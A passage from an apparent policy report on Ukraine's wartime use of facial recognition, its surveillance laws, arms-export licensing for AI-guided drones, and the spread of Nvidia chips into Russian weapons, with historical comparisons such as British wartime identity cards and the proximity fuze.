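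Ton-That himself worried that someone might detain a supposed traitor because of a wrong match. Clearview trained investigators to look for confirmation, such as a tattoo visible in both photographs. It also required a case number and a type of crime for every search, and gave each agency an administrator who could audit colleagues and close accounts. These are useful controls, but the administrator works for the agency that wants the results. Requiring a case number also suits a murder investigation better than checks on a queue of cars, where there may be no case to cite.

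The legal basis for facial recognition in Ukraine was weak from the beginning. *Facial Recognition Technologies and Ukraine* (Liudva, 2023) found that the country lacked applicable provisions for such tools and legal safeguards for personal data. Secrecy about the tools makes oversight even harder. When an interviewer asked Fedorov how the government would use Clearview, he said that "most of these use cases would not be public", according to Biometric Update's *Miami police use Clearview’s facial recognition in shoplifting investigations*. Officials were also reluctant to tell advocates how long they kept the data.

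Clearview's future is uncertain. The British data regulator, the ICO, fined it £7.5 million in 2022 for collecting British residents' pictures and won an important appeal in October 2025, but Clearview then got permission to appeal further, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview was still fighting the fine a year later and argued that an order to delete data could end its business. The EU's AI Act bans systems that build face databases by scraping the internet. Ukraine wants to join the EU, so its police may have to give up Clearview even if the company survives. Only military and national security uses would clearly be exempt from the ban.

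### Surveillance at home

Kyiv had facial recognition cameras before any national law regulated them. A camera in the underground takes 10 to 30 pictures a second and sends the best five to a server, which keeps the data for a month, according to CEDEM's *Cameras with facial recognition on city streets. Is it legal?* A city company runs the system, and the interior ministry and the SBU develop the algorithms.

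Bill 11031 would create a single national platform for video monitoring of public safety. The Cairo Review describes the proposal as covering streets, schools, businesses and hospitals, with live facial recognition and storage of personal data for up to 15 years, compared with one month in Kyiv. If the cameras checked a million faces a day, the false-match rate from the checkpoint example would produce 1,500 wrong matches daily.

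Another bill, 11228-1, would give the SBU direct, automated access to databases that state and local bodies run, including confidential information. In November 2025 it was waiting for its second reading. Supporters can argue that the SBU needs fast access because Russian agents recruit saboteurs in Ukrainian cities and investigators may have only hours to find them. The system could meet that need and still limit access by letting an officer open a record at once but requiring him to justify it to a judge within a day.

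Unlike the systems in these two bills, the mobilisation register, Oberih, is already in use. A 2024 law gave men aged 18 to 60 sixty days to update their details, which they could do through an app called Reserve+. The register also draws information from other state databases. The army must know whom it can call up, and a digital register can be fairer than officers stopping men in the street. If the register were combined with live facial recognition, though, any camera could be used to find men for mobilisation.

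Ukraine's constitution allows the state to restrict privacy and the secrecy of correspondence during martial law, but several of the most intrusive powers are in ordinary statutes.

| Power | Legal basis | After martial law |
|---|---|---|
| Curfews, document checks and searches at checkpoints | Law on martial law | Ends |
| Prosecutors authorising covert surveillance when no judge is available | Wartime clause in the Code of Criminal Procedure | Ends |
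| Police cameras and software that analyses their footage | Law on the National Police | Continues |
| SBU surveillance for national security | Law on counter-intelligence | Continues |
| Register of people liable for service | Military registration laws | Continues |
| National video monitoring | Bill 11031 | Would continue |

Liudva found that these ordinary laws leave officials very wide discretion. A court authorises some covert surveillance in advance but doesn't review it afterwards. The people under surveillance aren't told, so they can't challenge it. The parliamentary ombudsman is the only supervisor for personal data and can't impose fines. Two bills would have helped, one modelled on the EU's data protection rules and the other creating a commission with power to fine, but neither had made substantial progress by November 2025.

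Parliament's researchers largely agree with her. In a study of biometric data, the Research Service of the Verkhovna Rada (2026) found no rules on automated facial recognition in public places, no common retention periods and no specialised independent oversight. It noted, in effect, that a face, unlike a password, can't be changed once its data is stolen. It recommended a single law with a closed list of purposes.

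### The Russian comparison

Russia has used similar tools against protesters. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police apparently used facial recognition to identify him from pictures online and then to find him in the metro, and a court fined him. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his privacy and freedom of expression. By then Reuters had reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that cameras had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters.

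In 2023 Moscow's military commissar said that recruiters would use the same network of city cameras to find conscripts. A Russian law passed that spring treats a summons as delivered once it has been in an online register for seven days, even if the man never sees it. He is barred from leaving the country, and if he fails to report he can lose the right to drive or borrow money. In Ukraine, a recruitment office has to ask a court to suspend a man's right to drive.

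Ukraine has not built a comparable system for hunting the government's opponents. Thousands protested openly against Fedorov's dismissal in July 2026, while the country was at war. The difference comes mainly from Ukraine's politics, press and courts rather than its surveillance laws, which would do little to stop a worse government from doing the same. Ukrainians can also still take their state to the European Court of Human Rights, whereas Russia left the court's system in 2022.

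### Britain's identity cards

Britain introduced identity cards in the first month of the Second World War. The National Registration Act of 1939 was intended mainly to organise conscription and labour, run rationing and provide population figures. Officials counted the population on 29 September and issued a card to everyone. People had to show it to a police officer on request, or take it to a police station within two days.

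Other departments found new uses for the cards. By 1950, five years after the war ended, 39 government agencies were drawing on the records, and police habitually asked for cards during routine stops. No single new use was especially sinister, and rationing, one of the original purposes, continued until 1954.

In December 1950 a constable named Harold Muckle stopped Clarence Willcock, who was driving in north London, and asked for his card. Willcock refused to show it, then or later. Magistrates convicted him but imposed no punishment, and he appealed, arguing that the emergency for which the Act was passed had ended.

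He lost because the Act was to remain in force until the government formally declared that emergency over, which it had never done. But in *Willcock v Muckle* (1951), the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, sharply criticised the police for routinely demanding cards. He said Parliament had passed the Act for wartime security, and that using it in this way turned law-abiding people into lawbreakers and made them resent the police.

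The judgment embarrassed the authorities and encouraged a public campaign. A Conservative government took office that October, wanting to cut costs and wartime controls. It abolished the cards in February 1952, by which time they had been in use for longer after the war than during it. But the new National Health Service had adopted the registration numbers and kept using them for decades.

### Limits to set while the war continues

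The British Act failed to confine the cards to their original purposes. A Ukrainian law on facial recognition could list the permitted purposes, such as identifying the dead, finding abducted children and investigating war crimes. If the State Bureau of Investigation wanted to search for drug dealers too, it would have to persuade parliament to add that purpose. The Research Service proposes a similar ban on secondary use without a separate legal basis. Any such limit will sometimes stop officials from doing something useful.

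Parliament could let each power lapse on a fixed date, say six months after martial law ends and in any case every two years, unless it votes to renew it. The date shouldn't depend on the government announcing that the emergency has ended, since the government benefits from saying nothing. Clearview's accounts are cloud logins, so an agency could set them to close on the day the power lapses.

Different kinds of data need different retention periods. Images of people who passed a checkpoint without trouble could be deleted within days. Footage of strikes should stay in a sealed archive for years, because deleting it quickly would destroy evidence of unlawful attacks. Deleting a frame doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it, so any blurring has to happen before training. The law would also have to cover copies in other systems, or Ukraine will have its own version of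 the problem with the health service numbers.

Auditing Clearview searches would take little time. Ukrainian officials made an average of about 17,500 searches a month up to late 2023. If 1 percent were improper, a random sample of 300 would contain at least one of them 95 percent of the time. At ten minutes each, checking the sample would take 50 hours, less than a third of one auditor's month. The auditor would have to come from outside the agency and have access to its case files, because an officer searching for personal reasons, such as to look up a former wife, can enter any case number.

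## How wartime exports are licensed

Ukrainian auditors have no authority over foreign armies that buy Ukrainian drones. Ukraine's main control over these buyers is the export permit, because officials can attach conditions to it before anything leaves the country. In 2026 the government rewrote the permit rules, mainly to speed up sales.

### From near-closure to a fast track

Ukraine never formally banned arms exports, but after February 2022 officials largely stopped them by withholding permits. Matviienko (2026), in *The Red Tape of Ukraine’s Semi-Open Arms Exports*, explains that the interdepartmental commission on exports, which sits under the National Security and Defence Council, either did not meet or rejected every application. The few exports that continued were mostly components for weapons Ukraine had delivered earlier.

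In September 2025, after months of lobbying by arms makers, Zelensky promised "controlled export". On 10 February 2026 he approved the 17 members of a revived commission, according to Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine launches controlled arms exports*. The first wartime licences followed within two days. Kohanets and Frolova report in *Ukraine’s Drone Boom Goes Global as Kyiv Secures First Wartime Defense Exports* that a source told Reuters dozens of applications had succeeded.

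On 28 April Zelensky announced that exports would take place under Drone Deals. Vakulina's *Ukraine says it will open arms exports with 'Drone Deals'* reports that he limited the offer to countries that had supported Ukraine since 2022. But three Gulf states, all of which have kept good relations with Moscow, had already signed ten-year defence partnerships, so the test of support is evidently flexible.

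On 1 July, the Cabinet passed Resolution 875, which approved a procedure for these sales that officials call the fast track. Soon afterwards the commission stopped work again because the Security Council had a new secretary, who brought in his own team. The pause lasted a little over a month, and Davyd Aloian became the commission's chair on 9 September, according to LB.ua's *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек* (2026) ("What is happening with the Drone Deal and when the fast track will start working").

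### An application under the July procedure

A Ukrainian firm can sell guided FPV drones to a foreign army only if the buyer's country has a Drone Deal and appears on a list that the Ministry of Foreign Affairs updates every quarter. The drone must also have a supply code, or the forces must have formally adopted it. Codification now opens foreign markets as well as the domestic one, so its weak checks on software matter to buyers abroad. The export procedure also covers technologies and technical documentation, such as the drawings a foreign factory needs to build the drone.

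The contract must be worth at least 15 million hryvnias, or about $335,000, unless the firm is selling components. At the Lupynis-10's domestic price, the minimum is equivalent to 732 drones. An army that wants 50 drones for a trial has to use a slower route, although a small trial order is probably the safest kind of sale.

The firm registers with the State Service for Export Control. It must show that it can fill the export order and its Ukrainian state contracts at the same time, according to Avellum's *Ukraine opens controlled exports of weapons and defence technologies* (2026). It no longer needs a separate negotiation permit, which could take up to a year to get, according to NAKO's *Ukraine’s wartime arms exports*.

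The firm must then document who is buying. Under the rules in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The Government streamlines technology and weapons transfers under the Drone Deal*, neither the buyer nor any intermediary may be under sanctions or Russian control, have Russian citizens among its owners or executives, or hold a stake in a Russian company. For transfers of technology, the buyer's government must also promise not to pass anything on without Ukraine's written consent.

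With its application, the firm submits proof that it has paid a fee of 20 percent of the value of finished products and technology, or 30 percent of the value of components. The procedure has no mechanism for refunding the fee if officials refuse the application, according to Chambers and Partners' *New procedure for the export of weapons and defence technologies*.

The export service has 30 days to decide, within which the Ministry of Defence has 20 days to respond and the SBU and the two intelligence agencies have 15. If any of them misses its deadline, it is treated as having consented. This prevents an unanswered request from blocking a sale for months, but it also means that a permit doesn't prove that anyone at the ministry examined the software. The ministry gets only 10 days to respond on technology exports, even though Ukraine can stop shipping drones to a buyer who misbehaves but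 can't take back the knowledge of how to build them.

The commission still reviews sales to countries without a Drone Deal or under a partial embargo, sales to which the security services object, and goods that Ukraine's international obligations restrict. Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine introduces a controlled arms export framework* (2026) adds goods on the Ministry of Defence's list of critical items, but the ministry itself describes these items as prohibited from transfer. If interceptors are on the list, for which they are an obvious candidate, the first account would allow their export with the commission's approval and the second would rule it out.

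The ministry can also block a sale because Ukraine's forces need the goods, but it must then sign a contract for them within 30 days. If it doesn't, the firm can reapply and the ministry can't refuse for the same reason again. The rule prevents officials from reserving weapons they never buy. It also means that if the ministry needs interceptors but has run out of money, a richer customer can buy them instead.

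### The slower routes

Matviienko describes three other export routes for firms that can't use the July procedure. A maker can obtain its own authorisation from the Cabinet, sell through one of six state arms-trading companies, which take a share of the price, or join Defence City, a legal regime that gives arms makers tax breaks and simpler permits. Kinstellar's *Ukraine simplifies export control procedure for military and dual use goods* (2026) describes a fourth route, open since January 2026, for transfers under a treaty that specifies the goods, the parties and the end-use obligations.

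| Route | Time | Commission's role |
|---|---|---|
| Maker with its own authorisation | Six months or more, then up to 90 days per contract | Reviews every sale |
| State arms-trading company | About one to two months | Reviews every sale |
| Defence City | 15 days for a preliminary permit | Reviews every sale |
| Treaty that specifies the transfer | 15 days | Main checks take place before the treaty's approval |
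| July 2026 procedure | 30 days | Reviews exceptions |

Defence City grew from 31 firms in May to 63 in October, as Vivdych reports in *31 in May, 63 now* (2026). Young companies often can't join because applicants need a full financial year of audited revenue. The July resolution also exempts many manufacturers with state contracts from Cabinet authorisation, so the first row of the table should matter less in future.

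### Surplus drones and short supplies

Ukraine's factories can make far more weapons than the state can afford. The Ministry of Defence expected the industry to be able to produce about $50 billion worth in 2026, while the state would buy at most $13 billion worth, according to OSW's *Exports under special supervision*. Zelensky said in April that surplus capacity had reached 50 percent in some areas. Demand abroad rose sharply after the war in Iran, in which armed forces used missiles costing millions of dollars to shoot down drones costing tens of thousands.

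But surplus capacity here means the state has run out of money to buy more weapons, and soldiers may still be short of them. Syrskyi, who had by then lost his command, told LB.ua in September that supplies in the first half of the year had met only 15 to 20 percent of the army's needs. Interceptors in particular are hard to call surplus, since Russia launched nearly 1,000 drones at Ukraine within 24 hours in late March.

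An export harms the front if it uses engineers or parts that a Ukrainian order needed. If the production line would otherwise have stood idle, the sale takes nothing from the army and may pay for a second line. Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian maker of drones and gun turrets, told the news site Censor.NET that its main constraints were shortages of engineers and safe premises (*Government expands arms export opportunities*). Money from abroad relieves those shortages only slowly.

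Kyiv also wants political influence from exports. OSW reports that the government expects to choose its partners partly by how much they support Ukraine against Russia. Opponents of exports used to fear that donors would instead stop giving weapons to a country that was selling its own.

Strict export limits can also weaken Ukraine's control over its technology. In an October 2025 survey, 51 percent of makers were considering moving production abroad, and 61 percent of those named export limits as a reason. Once a company designs and builds its drones in another country, that country decides who may buy them. Licensing strict enough to drive the best firms away would leave Ukraine supervising mainly the weaker ones.

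### How the fee affects a sale

Tetiana Uzhvii of the drone maker BlueBird Tech warned that the 20 percent fee could consume a company's entire profit, as Laichter reports in *Why Ukraine’s fast-track arms export plan remains stuck on paper* (2026). This would happen if a firm exported drones at the highest price it may charge the state. Ukraine's pricing rules cap profit on state sales at 25 percent of production costs, so a drone that costs $400 to make sells for at most $500. If the firm exported it at that price, the $100 fee would take the whole profit.

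Let C be the production cost and m the foreign price as a multiple of the maximum domestic price. If officials calculate the fee from the contract price, the firm earns

0.8 × 1.25mC − C = (m − 1)C.

The firm earns 0.25C at home, so exporting is equally profitable when m is 1.25, meaning foreigners pay a quarter more than Ukraine does. Wealthy buyers pay much more than that. Laichter compares a Ukrainian FPV drone bought for about $513 with a Pentagon programme that offers $4,500 for a drone with similar key specifications. After a 20 percent fee, the maker would receive $3,600, though American requirements may make the drone more expensive to build.

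The state charges its highest fee, 30 percent, on components, which can't strike a target by themselves and often have thin margins. Laichter cites an example from Anastasiia Mishkina of the industry association Tech Force in UA, in which a Chinese sensor sells for $150 and a Ukrainian equivalent costs $120 to make. If the Ukrainian firm matches the Chinese price, the fee leaves it with $105, a loss of $15 on each sensor. Officials could use the list of critical goods to keep scarce parts for Ukrainian factories, if that is the fee's purpose.

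### What the permit leaves open

The conditions mostly concern who ends up with the weapon rather than how it works. The fullest published list is in *New Export Control Procedure for Military and Dual-Use Products* (2026), a guide for foreign buyers by the law firm CMS.

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Re-export | Needs Ukraine's prior written permission |
| End use | Guarantees from the buyer's state, and possible checks after delivery |
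| Changes to software | A foreign producer that uses Ukrainian technology must report them to Ukraine |
| Trained models | No separate condition |
| Human approval of strikes | None |
| Surveillance tools | No separate condition |

The re-export rules do not make clear whether the buyer's government must give guarantees for finished products or only for technology, according to the American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine's *Ukraine Introduces New Export Control Procedures*. Under the general rules, every buyer needs an end-user certificate that prohibits re-export, so officials could keep demanding one.

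The duty to report software changes is useful, but it applies after the change and doesn't clearly give Ukraine a right to refuse. Suppose a foreign factory builds a Ukrainian interceptor whose operator must confirm each target, and an update then removes the confirmation and adds vehicles to the target list. The factory meets its duty by sending Ukraine the documents. It is also unsettled whether the Ukrainian maker may send such an update to a customer whose permit covered the old version.

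A permit should have a separate condition for trained models, because a buyer could copy the software that recognises armoured vehicles from one drone and install it in thousands of others. The ban on passing on technology might cover such copying, but the permit should prohibit it explicitly. It should also specify whether the buyer may retrain the model on targets it chooses.

Surveillance tools raise a similar problem. The April framework allowed exports of software and integration services, according to C4ISRNET. Software that finds soldiers in drone video could also track people at a demonstration. The published checks on buyers cover sanctions, terrorism and ties to Russia, but they don't cover how a police force treats the political opposition.

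The Ministry of Defence or the commission could add conditions to a particular sale, and a Drone Deal could contain stricter terms than the resolution. Ukraine may also cancel a permit if it sees a risk that the exports will be used in ways contrary to its international obligations, which presumably include humanitarian law. But the threat of cancellation works best if the buyer knows in advance which uses would lead to it.

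### What international regimes add

Ukraine belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate controls on conventional weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. Its members agree on common lists of controlled items, but each government decides whether to allow a sale. The lists include military drones and software designed for them, so they probably cover a recognition model made for a weapon. They also cover certain tools for breaking into devices and intercepting communications, but not ordinary facial recognition. Russia is also a member and can block any new entry on autonomous weapons, because the group decides by consensus.

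The Missile Technology Control Regime, which both countries have also joined, classifies drones by range and payload. Members should almost always refuse to export a system that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and should examine drones with the same range but a smaller payload case by case. Ukraine's long-range attack drones can fall under these rules, which helps explain why the commission still reviews sales affected by missile commitments. Short-range interceptors don't fall under them, whether a person or software chooses the target.

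The Arms Trade Treaty comes closest to filling the gap. It requires an exporting state to assess whether the buyer might use the weapons for serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, and to refuse the export if the risk is overriding. Ukraine signed the treaty in 2014 but had not ratified it by 2025. The treaty's weapon categories also predate the widespread use of cheap drones, so it is debatable whether they include a small interceptor. Ukraine could add the same risk assessment to its own licensing procedure without waiting for ratification, and apply it to every weapon with target-recognition software.

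### Agreements, permits and deliveries

Sources differ on the number of Drone Deals. The Ministry of Defence named three at the end of June, with the Netherlands, Lithuania and Latvia, and said that Denmark was also taking part. Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine introduces a special mechanism for arms exports* counted nine by 8 July, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and about 20 more under negotiation. Rozouvan's *Ukraine approves mechanism for partner countries to procure Ukrainian weapons* reports Zelensky's figure of 27 countries, which must include some still negotiating.

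The fast track had produced no permits by early October. Laichter reported in late September that officials had finished neither the list of eligible countries nor the list of critical goods, so manufacturers didn't know what they could sell or to whom.

The commission was much more productive. Between February and 10 October it processed more than 400 applications and approved over 90 percent of them, Aloian said, according to Ukrinform. Only 18 companies had permission to sell finished weapons. Most of the other approvals probably concerned components, technology and joint production. One approval let Frontline Robotics transfer technology to its German joint venture, which makes drones mainly for Ukraine's army.

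Nobody has published a total for deliveries. C4ISRNET reports that the American government bought an initial 1,000 P1-SUN interceptors in April. Ukraine has also agreed to export drones for a Pentagon plan, according to a source cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine agrees to export drones to US for Pentagon plan, source says*. Announcements usually concern agreements, and an agreement does not mean that a permit has been issued or that anything has been delivered.

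### Red tape and caution

The industry has lost orders because of delays. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that he had turned down a Western government's request for 1,500 interceptors, although he could have built them within weeks without affecting his other contracts. According to UNN, Ihor Fomenko, who leads an association of more than 700 defence companies, said that Gulf states' interest in Ukrainian interceptors had faded as the technology advanced. He wants fees of 5 to 7 percent for drones, payable after the contract is complete, and a list of forbidden countries instead of the list of permitted ones.

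He is right about the timing of the fee. A firm that applies to export $4.5 million worth of drones has to risk $900,000 on a decision it can't control. If officials refuse one application in ten, the expected loss is $90,000, but a small company might not survive losing the full $900,000. Charging the fee after the customer pays would cost the state little and would not weaken any check.

The proposal for a list of forbidden countries is harder to accept. Such a list would presumably name Russia's partners, and every other government would qualify for the fast track, including some that use their armies against their own people. Ukraine also has good reason to fear that its recognition models will leak to Russia.

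The commission also has a potential conflict of interest. Since October, its members have included a representative of the state arms company Ukrainian Defence Industry, according to LB.ua, and that company may compete with the private firms whose applications it helps to judge. OSW fears that selective licensing will favour businesses close to the authorities. Fixed deadlines and written reasons for refusal reduce that danger.

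Officials spent the months of waiting on unfinished lists and a dispute over money, so the delay made licensing little more cautious. Ukraine could decide most applications faster and still look more closely at the few that involve software able to choose or pursue a target.

### An interceptor for a Gulf state

In a hypothetical case, a Ukrainian firm applies to sell 1,500 AI-guided interceptors at $3,000 each to a Gulf state that has a Drone Deal. Ukraine pays $2,000 for the same model. The contract is worth $4.5 million, well above the threshold, and the interceptor has a supply code. The buyer is the state's air force, which will use the interceptors to guard an airport and a desalination plant.

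Officials start with Ukraine's own needs. The firm can build 3,000 interceptors a month, and the Ministry of Defence has ordered 2,000, so the export would take six weeks of spare capacity. The fee on the contract price is $900,000, enough to buy 450 interceptors for Ukraine if the government spends it that way. The firm guarantees that state orders will come first. In this example, the model is on the critical list because Ukraine's air defence depends heavily on interceptors. The application goes to the commission.

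The commission should then assess how the software will perform in the buyer's airspace. Ukraine has closed its airspace to civilian flights, but the Gulf has some of the world's busiest airports. Suppose the software mistakes one in every 1,000 harmless aircraft for an attack drone. If ten friendly aircraft a day come within reach of a Ukrainian battery, the software will make one such mistake every 100 days on average. If 1,000 airliners, helicopters and hobby drones a day fly low enough to be within reach of a battery near the Gulf airport, it will make one a day. An operator who catches 90 percent of those mistakes will still miss one every ten days.

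Restricting when the battery is armed helps far more. If alerts last one hour a month and air traffic falls by 90 percent during them, about four harmless aircraft would come within reach each month. The software would make roughly one mistake in 20 years, or one in 200 years with the operator's check. The permit should require both safeguards, because they work best together.

The commission could approve 300 interceptors at once and the other 1,200 after a trial in local air traffic, with these conditions:

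- The air force arms the battery only during an alert, and an operator confirms every target. A commander may suspend confirmation only during a mass attack, after all civilian flights have landed or left the area.
- The software attacks only uncrewed aircraft. Adding vehicles or people to its targets requires a new permit.
- Any update that changes the targets or the operator's role needs Ukraine's written consent. The firm can send other fixes at once and report them afterwards.
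- The air force may not copy the recognition model, retrain it or install it in other weapons.
- The air force keeps a record of each launch and reports suspected false engagements to Ukraine within a week.

The buyer will probably accept the first condition readily, since it protects the state's own airliners. It has less reason to accept a ban on ground targets, and a competitor may offer an interceptor without that restriction. Ukraine's best leverage is its software updates, because attack drones keep changing and an interceptor without updates gradually stops recognising them. If the air force breaks the terms, Ukraine can withhold the updates and the remaining 1,200 interceptors.

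## How the technology spreads without a licence

The conditions on an export licence bind only buyers who apply for one. A Russian factory can get its chips from a reseller, and either army can pick up an enemy drone that failed to explode. Foreign volunteers take their skills home, and allied governments share designs with each other.

### A computer that costs a few hundred dollars

The Jetson Orin is a small computer from the American company Nvidia that takes in camera images and runs AI models without a link to a data centre. Students and robot makers use it. According to Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, it costs only a few hundred dollars, and investigators found it in the Molniya drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia.

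Ukraine's military intelligence keeps a public database of foreign parts in Russian weapons. In November 2026 it had nine entries for Nvidia, according to *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026). They covered weapons including the Lancet and V2U attack drones, the Shahed and a new cruise missile, the S-71M Monochrome. Each entry is for a type of part, so the total doesn't show how many weapons contain Nvidia parts. Finding a module in a weapon also doesn't prove what the module did. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine wrote in *War&Sanctions* (2026) only that the one in the Monochrome "may indicate" the use of AI.

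Nvidia ended direct sales to Russia in 2022. The Monochrome's module came out a year later, as OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* notes, so it can't be left over from old stock. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used customs data to trace how such goods arrive. Russian companies have bought more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products since the full-scale invasion, most of them under sanctions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*. More than 300 firms supplied them, from countries including the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China. Most made a single delivery. The head of one Finnish supplier is now charged with violating sanctions.

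Blacklists work poorly against companies that make only one sale. According to Pressorg24's *российские компании приобрели компоненты Nvidia на сумму свыше €100 млн* ("Russian companies acquired Nvidia components worth over €100 million"), the United States or the EU later sanctioned almost 80 of the suppliers, but a firm set up for one delivery loses little if the sanctions come afterwards. The €100 million covers all Nvidia products, and Jetsons may be a small part of it, but even 1 percent would buy 2,500 modules at €400 each.

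Parts can also reach Russia quickly. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) reports that a Geran-4 drone shot down near Kyiv contained American chips dated March 2026. The outlet is little known, so the report needs confirmation. If it is right, the drone was shot down at most about eight months after the chips were made.

Nvidia replies that the Jetson is a consumer product that it doesn't sell in Russia, though resellers offer it widely. It told Gizmodo, for *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, that it can't track products after a sale but will act if a customer violates American export controls. This is a fair answer for a second-hand module that a student sold online, but a weaker one for new modules sold in bulk, because a distributor can ask why a company that makes no robots wants 500 of them. If a recovered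 module has a legible serial number, Nvidia may also be able to trace it to the distributor that received it and ask where it went next.

### What chip controls can do at this price

American companies have needed a licence to send computers to Russia since February 2022, and the US government planned to refuse almost every request, TechCentral reported at the time. Sales to other countries are much freer. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*, writes that export controls cover AI accelerators but not hardware that runs models locally. At the end of November, American officials were considering controls on Nvidia's Jetson chips but had not decided which ones to include, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026), which does not name the officials.

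Controls don't stop people from smuggling even much more expensive chips. On 3 December Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's advanced chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Controls can still raise the price. If a module costs c and inspectors stop a share s of shipments, each module that arrives costs the buyer an average of

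c / (1 − s).

At $400 per Jetson module, stopping half the shipments raises the cost of each module delivered to $800, and stopping nine in ten raises it to $4,000. Even $4,000 adds only 11 percent to the cost of a $35,000 long-range drone, and the module would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate from 40 to about 45 percent. On a $500 FPV drone, an $800 module would have to raise the hit rate by 160 percent to pay for itself. Strict controls could therefore make Jetsons too expensive for most cheap drones, but they would barely affect missiles and long-range drones.

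The controls also wouldn't stop last-mile guidance. Ukrainian makers add it for about a tenth of a drone's price, or less than $50, so it evidently runs on much cheaper hardware than a Jetson. The controls would matter more for software that searches for its own targets, which needs more computing power, but Russia could turn to Chinese chips. EconoTimes reports that these may be slower and that switching means revising and retesting the software, so a cut-off might mean months of extra work for Russian engineers.

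### What a wreck gives away

The Molniya drones' modules had no encryption, so Ukrainian investigators could read their terrain images and target lists within seven weeks of the Zaporizhzhia attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

This information is useful for defence. Officials in Zaporizhzhia told Kramer that Russia had been aiming test drones at fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. A petrol station owner who knows that the software looks for propane tanks can move them or screen them from view. Air defence crews can use the terrain images to estimate which way the drones will come and decide where to wait. A complete copy of the recognition model would be even more useful, because engineers could use it to test which disguises work.

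Encryption makes all of this harder, but a drone that flies without a radio link has to carry its own decryption key, which a skilled laboratory may eventually find. Tamper response, which erases the key when someone opens the device, gives better protection, but a fault could trigger it and disable a working weapon.

Encryption can also hide evidence of an unlawful attack. If the Russian makers had encrypted the Molniya's code, Ukraine could have shown that the drone had no antenna but probably not what its software was meant to attack. An army that encrypts its weapons' software should therefore give independent inspectors an unencrypted copy of each model and target list.

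### The proximity fuze

In the Second World War, the United States and Britain held back the proximity fuze for fear that Germany would copy it. The fuze was a small radio set in the nose of a shell. It sent out a signal and set off the shell when the reflection showed that a target was close, so gunners no longer needed a direct hit or a perfectly set timer. The cruiser USS Helena first shot down a Japanese aircraft with it in January 1943. That year about a quarter of the US Navy's five-inch anti-aircraft shells had the fuze, and they accounted for roughly half of the hits, which made each one about three times as likely to score a hit as an ordinary shell.

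Ships could use the fuze because unexploded shells sank, but the Allied chiefs of staff banned it over land where German troops might recover one. They mainly feared that Germany would copy the fuze and use it against Allied bombers, which flew in large, tight formations. Gunners in England could use it against V-1 flying bombs in the summer of 1944 because the shells fell into the sea or on British soil. Guns on the coast destroyed 17 percent of V-1s in their first week there and 74 percent in the last week of August, though new radar and gun-aiming computers accounted for part of the increase.

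The chiefs lifted the ban that autumn, and the artillery began using the fuze against German troops in December, during the Battle of the Bulge. Shells now burst above the ground, so foxholes gave little protection. General George Patton claimed that one bombardment killed 702 Germans trying to cross a river.

Allied soldiers had fought from Normandy to the German border without this help, and some probably died as a result, though nobody can say how many. The ban did less harm than the six months suggest, because production was limited for much of the war and the Navy needed the fuzes too.

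The ban's effect is also hard to judge. Germany had worked on proximity fuzes but never used one in combat. Its troops reportedly captured some 20,000 American fuzes during the Battle of the Bulge and did not use them. Perhaps Germany couldn't have copied the fuze anyway, but a sample captured in 1943 would have been much more dangerous, because by the time of the Bulge Germany was less than five months from surrender and its industry was collapsing.

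The ban also covered only one way of losing the secret, and espionage was another. In December 1944 Julius Rosenberg, an American engineer spying for the Soviet Union, handed his Soviet contact a complete fuze.

A simple calculation shows why the chiefs' decision could reasonably change. Suppose the war will last N more months and the enemy needs k months to copy a captured weapon. Let g be the monthly benefit of using the weapon and L the monthly harm once the enemy has it too. If k is less than N, using it now does more good than harm when

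gN > L(N − k).

If the war will last two more years and the enemy needs a year to copy the technology, the benefit has to be more than half the harm to justify using the technology now. If only six months of war remain, the enemy won't finish its copy in time, so there is no reason to wait.

CSIS estimates that drone hardware takes only a few weeks to copy, so Ukraine gains very little by holding it back. Recognition software with good encryption may take long enough to copy for the delay to matter. Ukraine's interceptors mostly come down on territory it controls, where Russia is less likely to recover them. Ukraine could therefore put its most valuable software in interceptors first and send simpler versions into occupied territory.

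### Pilots who take their skills home

In July 2025 the newsletter Intelligence Online reported that Mexican intelligence had warned Kyiv about volunteers with links to drug cartels. They had allegedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones, and Ukrainian security services were investigating. The report is plausible, since the Legion trained Spanish-speaking volunteers and cartels could use skilled drone pilots. But it relied on unnamed officials, and the investigation does not prove that anyone took the training back to a cartel.

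Cartels were using armed drones before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so they didn't get the idea from this war. Mexico's army counted five bomb attacks by drone in 2020, more than 100 in 2021, and 260 in 2023 by mid-August. Some cartel members may have learned to fly drones better from the war in Ukraine.

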